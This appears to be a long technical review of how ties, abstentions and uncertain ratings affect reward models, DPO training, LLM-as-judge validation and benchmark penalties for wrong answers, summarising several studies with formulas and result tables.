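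With the birds, the researchers had to choose a number for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed the accuracy greatly. They also had to decide how to spread the remaining doubt across the other answers. A worker who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be torn between that and one similar shape, or may have no idea. Spreading her doubt over every possible shape made the corrections much less useful.

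To avoid these guesses, 89 people gave percentages for all the features of two birds each. Models trained on labels treated as certain didn't handle these answers well, and training on the older certainty codes helped only partly. People also tended to give too little to unlikely features and too much to likely ones, and many answers were exactly 50, the form's default value. Someone who couldn't see a bird's back still had to spread percentages over its possible colours, so the form again recorded ignorance as numbers.

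Collins and colleagues also tried different values for "uncertain" in the *CheXpert* data. The value used in training made little difference, but only about 5% of the labels were uncertain, which limited the possible effect. The value used in corrections mattered more, and zero was a poor choice because the model couldn't distinguish "uncertain" from "no".

### From images to preferences

A developer can apply the X-ray method directly to factual ratings. If pharmacists check a random sample of the claims that lay raters marked "unsure" and find 8% of them false, a target probability of 0.08 that such a claim is false is closer to the truth than 0, 0.5 or 1. She should check different kinds of claim separately, since atelectasis and consolidation may have needed different codings. She should also expect each "unsure" to be less informative than a radiologist's hedge, because the radiologist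 was trained to judge the image, while the lay rater may know nothing about the claim.

The main question in *CheXpert*, whether "uncertain" leans towards "yes" or "no", doesn't arise when raters compare two answers. "Uncertain" can lean towards "yes" for atelectasis because "yes" always means the same thing, whereas "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen. If the developer shuffles the answers, uncertain choices can't lean towards A on average, and coding them all as "A is better" would only add noise. They could still lean towards longer or more polite answers, but a panel could only report which answer its own members preferred, not whether the first rater was ignorant, torn or indifferent.

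## Training reward models with ties and non-answers

A developer who trains on comparisons can replace the Bradley-Terry model with a formula that gives a tie its own probability.

### Two models of a tie

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge names a winner only when the difference she perceives passes a threshold, and otherwise declares a tie, because she may not notice a small difference. Davidson's 1970 model keeps the odds of A winning rather than B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, and makes ties most likely when those odds are even. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapted both models to AI training in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

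Rao and Kupper's formulas are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A})}$$

where $\nu$ is at least 1 and the threshold is $\log \nu$. Davidson's are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\kappa\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\kappa\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\kappa\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

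Ties disappear when $\nu = 1$ or $\kappa = 0$, and each model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which means $\nu = 3$ and $\kappa = 1$. These settings give the following probabilities for a small and a large lead.

| A's lead | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bradley-Terry | 62% | – | 38% |
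| 0.5 | Rao and Kupper | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.5 | Davidson | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| 3 | Bradley-Terry | 95% | – | 5% |
| 3 | Rao and Kupper | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | Davidson | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The two models give different results when a developer drops the ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining choices favour A by 20 to 1 when its lead is 3, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the score gap stays correct. Under Rao and Kupper's, they favour A by 53 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry model would learn a gap of 4 instead of 3. To find out which model fits her raters better, the developer needs data that still contain the ties.

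### What forced choices do to the scores

In most preference datasets, raters had no option to mark a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model. They assumed that a rater who must break a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The share of raters who choose A is then $P(A \succ B) + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$.

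The proof subtracts the share who choose B from the share who choose A. The two halves of the tie cancel, so the difference between the learned probabilities must equal the difference between the true ones. Solving for the learned gap $\hat d$ in terms of the true gap $d$ gives

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the model underestimates how strongly people prefer the better answer. With $\nu = 3$, it learns a gap of 2.5 when the true gap is 3, and 0.38 when the true gap is 0.5. The error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$.

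Coding ties as 0.5 produces the same average target as breaking them with coin flips, so it shrinks the gaps just as much. If raters follow Davidson's model with $\kappa = 1$, either practice exactly halves every gap.

Shrinking the gap between two answers' scores does no harm when a developer only wants to pick the better one, because it still scores higher. The shrinkage matters more when she uses the scores to train a language model, because training balances higher scores against staying close to the original model, and smaller gaps give the scores less weight.

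The formula is exact only when each question has two answers. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, the formula shrinks each gap to 1.2, which puts A ahead of C by 2.4. But it shrinks the full gap of 3 between A and C to 2.5. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them. The coin-flip assumption is a larger weakness, because raters who are forced to choose may go by a cue such as length instead of choosing at random.

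Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the scores during training. At each step, the developer treats the model's current gap as the shrunken one, solves the formula for the true gap, and uses the result in the loss. As described, this seems to work backwards. Suppose the true gap is 3, so the forced labels imply 2.5. Training then stops when the corrected gap reaches 2.5, which leaves the model's own gap at about 2.1, further from 3 than the uncorrected 2.5. To recover 3, the developer would have to shrink the model's gap before comparing it with the labels.

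### The evidence for modelling ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu first simulated raters who followed Rao and Kupper's model. A reward model that allowed for ties recovered the true gaps slightly better than a Bradley-Terry model, with an average error 0.02 to 0.04 smaller.

Their other experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is

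$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training writes the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two together.

Applying the correction for shrinkage to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 forced choices, raised a very small model's accuracy on new comparisons from 53% to 60%. With a larger model, two language models used as judges chose the corrected version in 56% and 54% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. But shrinkage doesn't change which answer scores higher, so removing it shouldn't by itself improve accuracy. The gain may come from some other effect of the changed loss.

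Two language models also marked ties in the same dataset. One found 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on which model labels them. The tie-aware method beat ordinary DPO by more as the share of tied pairs in training rose, and it did best when every pair was a tie. That last result is little evidence of what a model can learn from ties, because DPO normally starts with the model identical to the original. The reward gap in every pair is then zero, and training on a tie doesn't change a gap that is already zero. The tie-aware model should therefore have stayed as it was. It won because ordinary DPO had trained on arbitrary winners and got worse.

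Chen, Yang and colleagues tested training on ties alongside clear preferences. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO, which treated the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, performed worse when they added the tied pairs. With the tied pairs, the DPO variants based on Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's models performed about as well as ordinary DPO without them, and stayed closer to the original model.

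Tests on new pairs give a better reason to keep ties. DPO trained only on clear pairs often scored one of two tied translations far above the other. Its score gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. The Rao-Kupper version recognised 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for the model trained only on clear pairs.

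Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used a similar method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. In one pair, the answers give the same facts about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois in a different order. Both scored 8.5, but the version commonly used for training labels one as preferred. Guo and colleagues counted equal scores as ties and trained on data with up to 30% ties. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO, but it also beat DPO on data without ties. On that data, it differs from DPO only by requiring a larger gap for each win, much like Llama 2's margin, so ties can't explain all of its advantage.

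The three groups also chose very different thresholds. In Rao and Kupper's model, where $\nu$ sets the threshold, two equally good answers tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. That probability is 24% with the value Guo and colleagues chose, 50% with the value Chen, Yang and colleagues chose, and 67% with the value Liu, Ge and Zhu used in most of their DPO experiments. None of the groups estimated the threshold from human ratings.

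### Graded labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that the extra formulas are unnecessary because a reward model has to rank answers, not predict how often people will call them equal. They keep the Bradley-Terry model and use graded targets, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same".

For this to work, the average label for each pair must equal the share of the population that prefers A. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the labels this way in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. On this view, a target of 0.5 doesn't shrink anything, because the score is meant to represent the share of people who prefer A. Liu, Ge and Zhu want it to represent an underlying strength of preference. The two papers therefore give the score different meanings, and accuracy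 tests can't settle which is right.

Finer labels reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With only two labels, a rater gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.16. If she can also answer 0.5, she can give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels lower a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise.

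To test this, they used a large reward model to produce the "true" share for each pair and drew labels from that share. The table shows how often small models picked the better answer on RewardBench, a test set from other sources.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
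| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties produced most of the improvement. But these simulated raters were designed to satisfy the assumption, and human raters may not satisfy it, especially if the developer codes "can't tell" as 0.5.

A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy against the "true" shares.

| Ties in training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: loss | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: loss |
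|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Ties hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench unless every training pair was a tie, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs. However, ties greatly reduced the loss. Both models trained without ties were so overconfident that their loss was above 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Training worked best when a quarter or half of the pairs were ties, but the ideal share probably depends on the data.

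*RENEW* compared dropping ties with coding them as 0.5 in three simulated puzzle environments. The effect was small and changed direction between environments. The simulator recorded a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally wrong, so the result applies to real ties, not to cases where a rater can't tell which prediction is better.

### Treating silence as a tie

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, makes the strongest claim for a tie option. Its method lets a labeller decline to choose when the difference between two answers is too small for it to detect. The method records these cases as ties, sorts them into "both good" and "both bad", and uses training objectives designed to favour good answers and limit unreliable updates. It can also use the ties in existing benchmarks, without new labels. Small language models that could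 declare ties gave better training data than larger models or human experts who had to choose.

The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's limits matters more than increasing its ability. But its comparison varies both the labellers' ability and whether they have a tie option. Measuring the effect of ability alone would require giving the larger models and the experts the tie option too.

Recording silence as a tie is reasonable if labellers miss only small differences, which is what Rao and Kupper assumed about human perception. But a weak labeller can also miss a large difference if it lacks the knowledge to see it. A small model may see no difference between two replies about ibuprofen even though one recommends a dangerous dose. Recording its silence as a tie then pulls the two replies' scores together. Sorting the pair could be worse, because if the same labeller does the sorting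 and calls both replies good, training may make the dangerous one more likely.

A developer can check whether ties and non-answers hide a real preference by asking better-informed people about those pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses the term "resolution loss" for a tie declared where human consensus finds a real difference. *GenArena* (2026) found that this happened often with a model that judged pairs of generated images. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, the model with a tie option declared a tie nearly 40% of the time and matched the human verdict only 54.9% of the time. Without the option, it matched 83.9% of the time. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on nearly three quarters of the pairs it had called ties, which means that many of those ties hid a useful "probably A".

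Mistaken ties do the most damage when a developer uses ties to teach the model what to ignore. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue that preference training makes a model value every feature that correlates with quality in its training data, even if all the labels are correct. If better answers also tend to be longer, the model learns to value length. They propose adding ties between equally good answers that differ in such features. But if a lay rater calls a safe and a dangerous dose "equal" because she can't judge them, the same method teaches the model to ignore the dose. Careful checking by raters helps, but as a discussion in the post's comments acknowledges, tie training can't get beyond what looks good to people who make a serious effort.

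### When raters split

When raters firmly disagree, their average rating can look like a tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several ratings per pair. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs with only slight preferences or ties. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and traced most of them to taste or ambiguous requests. Differences in length or detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases, and errors in the answers played a part in 14%. But the researchers couldn't see what each rater knew, so some apparent differences in taste may have been guesses.

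They then trained Bradley-Terry models on the majority's choices. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 79% | 75% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 66% | 67% |
| Raters split | 80% | 72% |
| Raters split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 73% |

The models' predictions were less confident on ties, but about as confident on pairs that split the raters as on pairs the raters agreed on. Training on every rater's label lowered confidence overall, but confidence was still similar on split and agreed pairs. One possible reason is that the responses in a split pair often differ visibly, for example in length, and the model has learned from other pairs which kind of response usually wins.

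Zhang, Wang and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean and a variance. They count a score difference between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. When two answers have the same mean and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts 79% ties. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of raters strongly preferring each answer. A model that gave each answer a single score could not distinguish these two cases.

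The new model picked winners about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model and was better at recognising split pairs. It ranked a random split pair as more divisive than a random other pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry models scored slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A developer who used even the better models to filter out divisive pairs would still make many mistakes.

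A wide distribution also doesn't show why people disagree. In forced-choice data, a 50–50 split could mean that half the raters firmly prefer each answer, that everyone finds them equal, or that nobody understood the question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices determine the average direction of preference. But collecting more of these choices can't distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict the same split. To distinguish them, the developer needs a "can't tell" button or several answers from the same person.

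Someone who needs only a ranking can leave pairs unranked when raters are split on them. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun) proposes this as an alternative to letting the majority overrule everyone else.

### Errors that accuracy doesn't show

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the answer that raters preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that this measure reveals little about bad labels.

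Wu first had 50 participants on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. Four times each, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

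This suggests that many choices weren't firm enough for people to defend them, though some people may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after people had made their choice. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

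Wu then trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average score gap fell much faster, halving when 16% of the labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

If a third of raters guess, about a sixth of the labels are reversed, because a coin flip matches the original label half the time. That would be enough to halve the smaller model's score gaps. Accuracy holds up because random errors don't change which answer the majority prefers until half the labels are reversed.

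The weaker signal can still affect the final system. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 questions and used the reward models to choose the best. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think it was working. The correlation between score and answer length also rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

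Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are more likely to be unsure about close pairs, but guessing would do less harm than reversing every label, because about half the guesses would be right.

### Options for a real "can't tell"

Suppose a rater has separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell", and presses "can't tell" when comparing two replies about ibuprofen. The reward model currently scores reply A two points higher than reply B. The table shows how strongly different ways of treating her answer would pull the scores together.

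| Treatment of "can't tell" | Pull towards equal scores |
|---|---|
| Tie, Rao and Kupper ($\nu = 3$) | 0.67 |
| Target of 0.5, Bradley-Terry | 0.38 |
| Tie, Davidson ($\kappa = 1$) | 0.23 |
| Tie, Rao and Kupper, with a threshold of 5 for this rater | 0.05 |
| Mask the pair | 0 |

**Masking**, the simplest option, leaves the pair out of the loss. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 but didn't compare it with anything else. The closest comparisons are in *RENEW*, which used exact ties, and *CheXpert*, which used uncertain X-ray reports.

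If raters have only a tie button, a developer could fit a separate threshold for each rater on each subject. If a lay rater calls nearly every medical pair a tie, including pairs on which pharmacists strongly agree, her threshold could be set well above the usual $\log 3$ (about 1.1). Her ties would then have almost no effect, as in the row with a threshold of 5, while a pharmacist's would still count. None of the tie models above does this. The developer would need enough ratings from each person on each subject, since someone who can't judge drug doses may be an excellent judge of poems.

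**A separate output** would let the model learn from the non-answer without changing the scores directly. If $a$ is 1 when the rater presses "can't tell" and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{abstain}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{choice}}$$

The first term trains the model to predict which raters will press the button on which pairs. The second trains the scores using only pairs where the rater gave a verdict. The developer could use the predictions to decide which new pairs need an expert. *CheXpert* tested a similar idea by giving "uncertain" its own class. For preferences, *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each pair is to be a tie. On MultiPref, its average estimate rose only from 8.1% for unanimous pairs to 9.0% for split pairs and 10.0% for pairs that most raters called ties. The estimate is therefore a weak signal of ties, and training an output on people's "can't tell" answers to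 preference questions remains a proposal.

**Widening the uncertainty estimate** means keeping the model's best guess about the gap but treating it as less reliable. Using "can't tell" answers this way is also only a proposal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested distributions as a way to represent disagreement between raters, not ignorance. The two need different treatment because a pharmacist's verdict should reduce uncertainty about a drug dose, but no expert can remove a real difference in taste. A developer can't tell from a single variance whether raters disagreed or didn't know.

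**Sending the pair to a better-informed rater** is the only option that adds the missing information, and developers already do something like it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large collection of preference data, the developers used web-searching models to label more complex tasks. They chose those tasks by difficulty, so their work doesn't test whether a rater's "can't tell" is a good signal of when to ask for help.

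Experts won't resolve every pair. In MultiPref, two screened experts judged each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that they disagreed 50.1% of the time. The developer should therefore ask the expert about the part that needs expertise, such as whether either reply recommends a dangerous dose. If two pharmacists agree on that but still prefer different replies, she can record the split as a difference in preference.

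## How judges and graders treat non-answers

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers have language models do much of the rating. Such a model, called a judge, reads the rating instructions and another model's answer, then returns a label such as "toxic" or "A is better". Non-answers cause trouble when the judge can't reach a verdict, or when the answer it is grading is itself "I don't know".

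### Items with more than one reasonable label

Before relying on a judge, developers usually check it against people. Several people rate each item in a test set, and the developer reduces their ratings to one "correct" label per item, then chooses the judge that matches these labels most often. According to Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, this can pick the wrong judge because many items have more than one reasonable label. Suppose a reply makes a sarcastic remark about a politician. A rater may find it toxic if "toxic" covers rudeness, and not toxic if the word covers only hatred. Both labels are reasonable because the instructions don't tell her which meaning to use. This isn't ignorance on her part, and it doesn't require any disagreement between raters.

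Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice, where a rater picks one label, with a "response set", where the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. The table shows 100 people judging two replies, assuming that those who find both labels reasonable choose at random when they have to pick one.

| What people think | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 35 | 0 |
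| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 65 | 30 |
| Either is reasonable | 0 | 70 |
| **Choose "toxic" when forced** | **35** | **35** |
| **Mark "toxic" as reasonable** | **35** | **70** |

A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the second reply, but the forced choices are the same for both replies.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this loss is general. Forced choices reveal how many people hold each response set only if every possible set has its own button. In the yes/no case, the three groups in the table must add up to 100, which leaves two unknown numbers, and forced choice supplies only one. A third button for "both are reasonable" would supply the other. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets, so the rater would have to tick all the labels that apply.

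The missing information matters because people and judges may break ties differently. Suppose people and a judge agree that 40 of 100 replies could take either label, but for these people always choose "not toxic" and the judge always returns "toxic". Their measured agreement can't exceed 60%, even if they agree completely about which labels are reasonable. A worse judge that breaks ties as people do could easily score higher.

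In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of their paper, with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced choices in a toxicity task and Mistral Small ranked second from last. But when they compared each judge's decisions about which outputs to remove with the decisions implied by people's response sets, Mistral Small was the best and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse. On another task, a standard measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's.

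The human data in these comparisons is partly simulated. The researchers had each judge answer in both formats, but the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of rates based on the judges' answers. For the fluency of summaries, the judges' rates ranged from 10% to 53%. If the rate for people is below about 20% to 30%, one of the ordinary measures, which compares the full spread of people's forced choices with the judge's, works almost as well as response sets. The 31% is therefore the worst case over a range of assumptions, and nobody has measured where people fall in that range on these tasks.

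A developer can measure it for her own task by having raters label some items in both formats. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as if raters had given response sets for every item. For new ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "maybe" button, with the instruction to press it whenever both labels are reasonable. Without that instruction, the lay rater who knows nothing about ibuprofen will press "maybe" too, and the developer will mistake the rater's ignorance for a vague question.

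### When a judge can answer "unknown"

An AI judge could also have a "can't tell" button, but models may not use it the way people do. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* gave three models logic problems in which they had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false, given some statements. It then added "Unknown" as a third option, though the correct answer was still always true or false. The table shows the results on the harder of two sets of 500 problems.

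| Model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 23% | 69% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76% | 54% | 39% |

On the easier set, the models chose "Unknown" 15% to 22% of the time. Adding that option made little difference on ordinary four-choice questions, such as medical exam questions.

The researchers reran the problems that the models had skipped, this time without the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

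When the researchers replaced the "Unknown" option with a meaningless word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The paper concludes that models have learned to imitate abstention, and that their non-answers reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer.

That conclusion seems too strong. A model that could solve a third of the skipped problems and guessed on the rest would also get about 66% right. Whether it should skip problems at that accuracy depends on how bad a mistake is, and the models were not given that information.

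The logic problems also come from datasets in which "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer, because the statements don't settle the conclusion. A model that answers "Unknown" after failing to find a proof may be wrongly concluding that none exists. That would explain why the models nearly always described the problem as unanswerable, and why they chose "Unknown" more often when the proof was longer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a separate program that checked the models' written reasoning found that it had already reached the correct answer in about 41% of the cases where they answered "Unknown".

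The study tested models that answer questions, not models that judge answers, so applying its findings to AI judges is an inference. But a judge asked "Does this reply contain a false claim: yes, no or can't tell?" faces the same form of problem as those on which the models abstained most. A developer who uses such a judge shouldn't rely on the reason it gives for abstaining. If it labels a clear question about ibuprofen unanswerable, she might rewrite the question instead of sending it to a pharmacist.

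She also shouldn't assume that the judge has no useful estimate. She can ask it for a verdict on the skipped items and have experts check a sample, as with human raters who press "unsure". If the forced verdicts are right 66% of the time, she can train on a target of 0.66 for the label the judge picked. Ties call for similar caution, since *GenArena* found that its image judge had a correct preference in many of the cases it called ties. The problem may shrink with better judges. In one family of models, instruction training made the small versions choose "Unknown" much more often, but had little such effect on the largest two.

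### What a wrong answer should cost

The cost of a mistake also determines when a model under test should answer "I don't know". Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold, much as Shah and Zhou's payment rule does for crowd workers. A comparison of two models shows the penalty's effect. Both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses and gets eight right.

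| Penalty $c$ | Answer if confidence is above | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −28 |

The same formula shows whether the models in the "Unknown" study skipped too many problems. Answering a problem with a 66% chance of being right earns an average of 0.66 points with no penalty for wrong answers and 0.32 points with a penalty of 1, but loses an average of 0.36 points with a penalty of 3. The models were therefore too cautious for graders with no penalty or a penalty of 1 and, on average, about right for a grader with a penalty of 3.

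Most tests of language models use the first row. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that this kind of grading keeps models guessing. It gives the example of a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model will get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that the tests developers compete on don't reward this. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer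 and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, however small the chance that a guess is correct.

One review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than an answer rated fair that contains invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds that four older benchmarks also give no credit for "I don't know". On the two multiple-choice benchmarks among them, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing and 0% by saying "I don't know".

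Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes. They prefer this to adding more tests for invented facts, because developers would still care most about the main benchmarks. The penalty comes from rearranging the formula above, so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). Some school exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

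Stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question matters as much as having one. A single model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model will win under some graders and a bold one under others, and nobody can say which is better. Choosing the right penalty for a medical question still takes judgement, but if it is stated, both the model and the people comparing models can take it into account.

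As with Shah and Zhou's rule, a 50% threshold is useless for yes/no questions, so a grader needs a penalty above 1 for those.

Ravikumar describes a 2025 index that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done at least as well as the other 33. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this. Current models may do better than those tested.

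### Training with a reward for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, so the best way to test it is to change the reward and see whether models change. Earlier training gives some indirect evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on a weight the question doesn't give. It compared two models with versions given further training in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning versions solved problems better but abstained 24% less on average, and they often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

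TruthRL, a training method from 2025, tests the incentive more directly. It rewards a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, which is the formula with a penalty of 1. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that TruthRL reduced the rate of invented facts by 19.1% compared with rewards that only distinguish right from wrong.

TIAR builds on TruthRL. In both methods, the model writes eight answers to each question during training. The program gives each answer a reward, subtracts the average reward of the eight and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. TIAR then adds an adjustment of $1 - 2\hat p$ to the abstentions only, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that were right.

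| Eight answers | $\hat p$ | Push towards "I don't know" in TruthRL | In TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | 17% | +0.71 | +1.37 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | 83% | −0.71 | −1.37 |

The table suggests that TruthRL already accounts for question difficulty, although Pan and colleagues argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. TruthRL compares each abstention with the group's average, which is lower on hard questions. TIAR strengthens this effect but still switches between encouraging and discouraging abstention when half of the attempts are right, so it doesn't change the threshold at which the model should abstain.

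The adjustment comes at the end because changing the reward for abstaining instead raised the group's average reward on hard questions. That weakened the push towards the few correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

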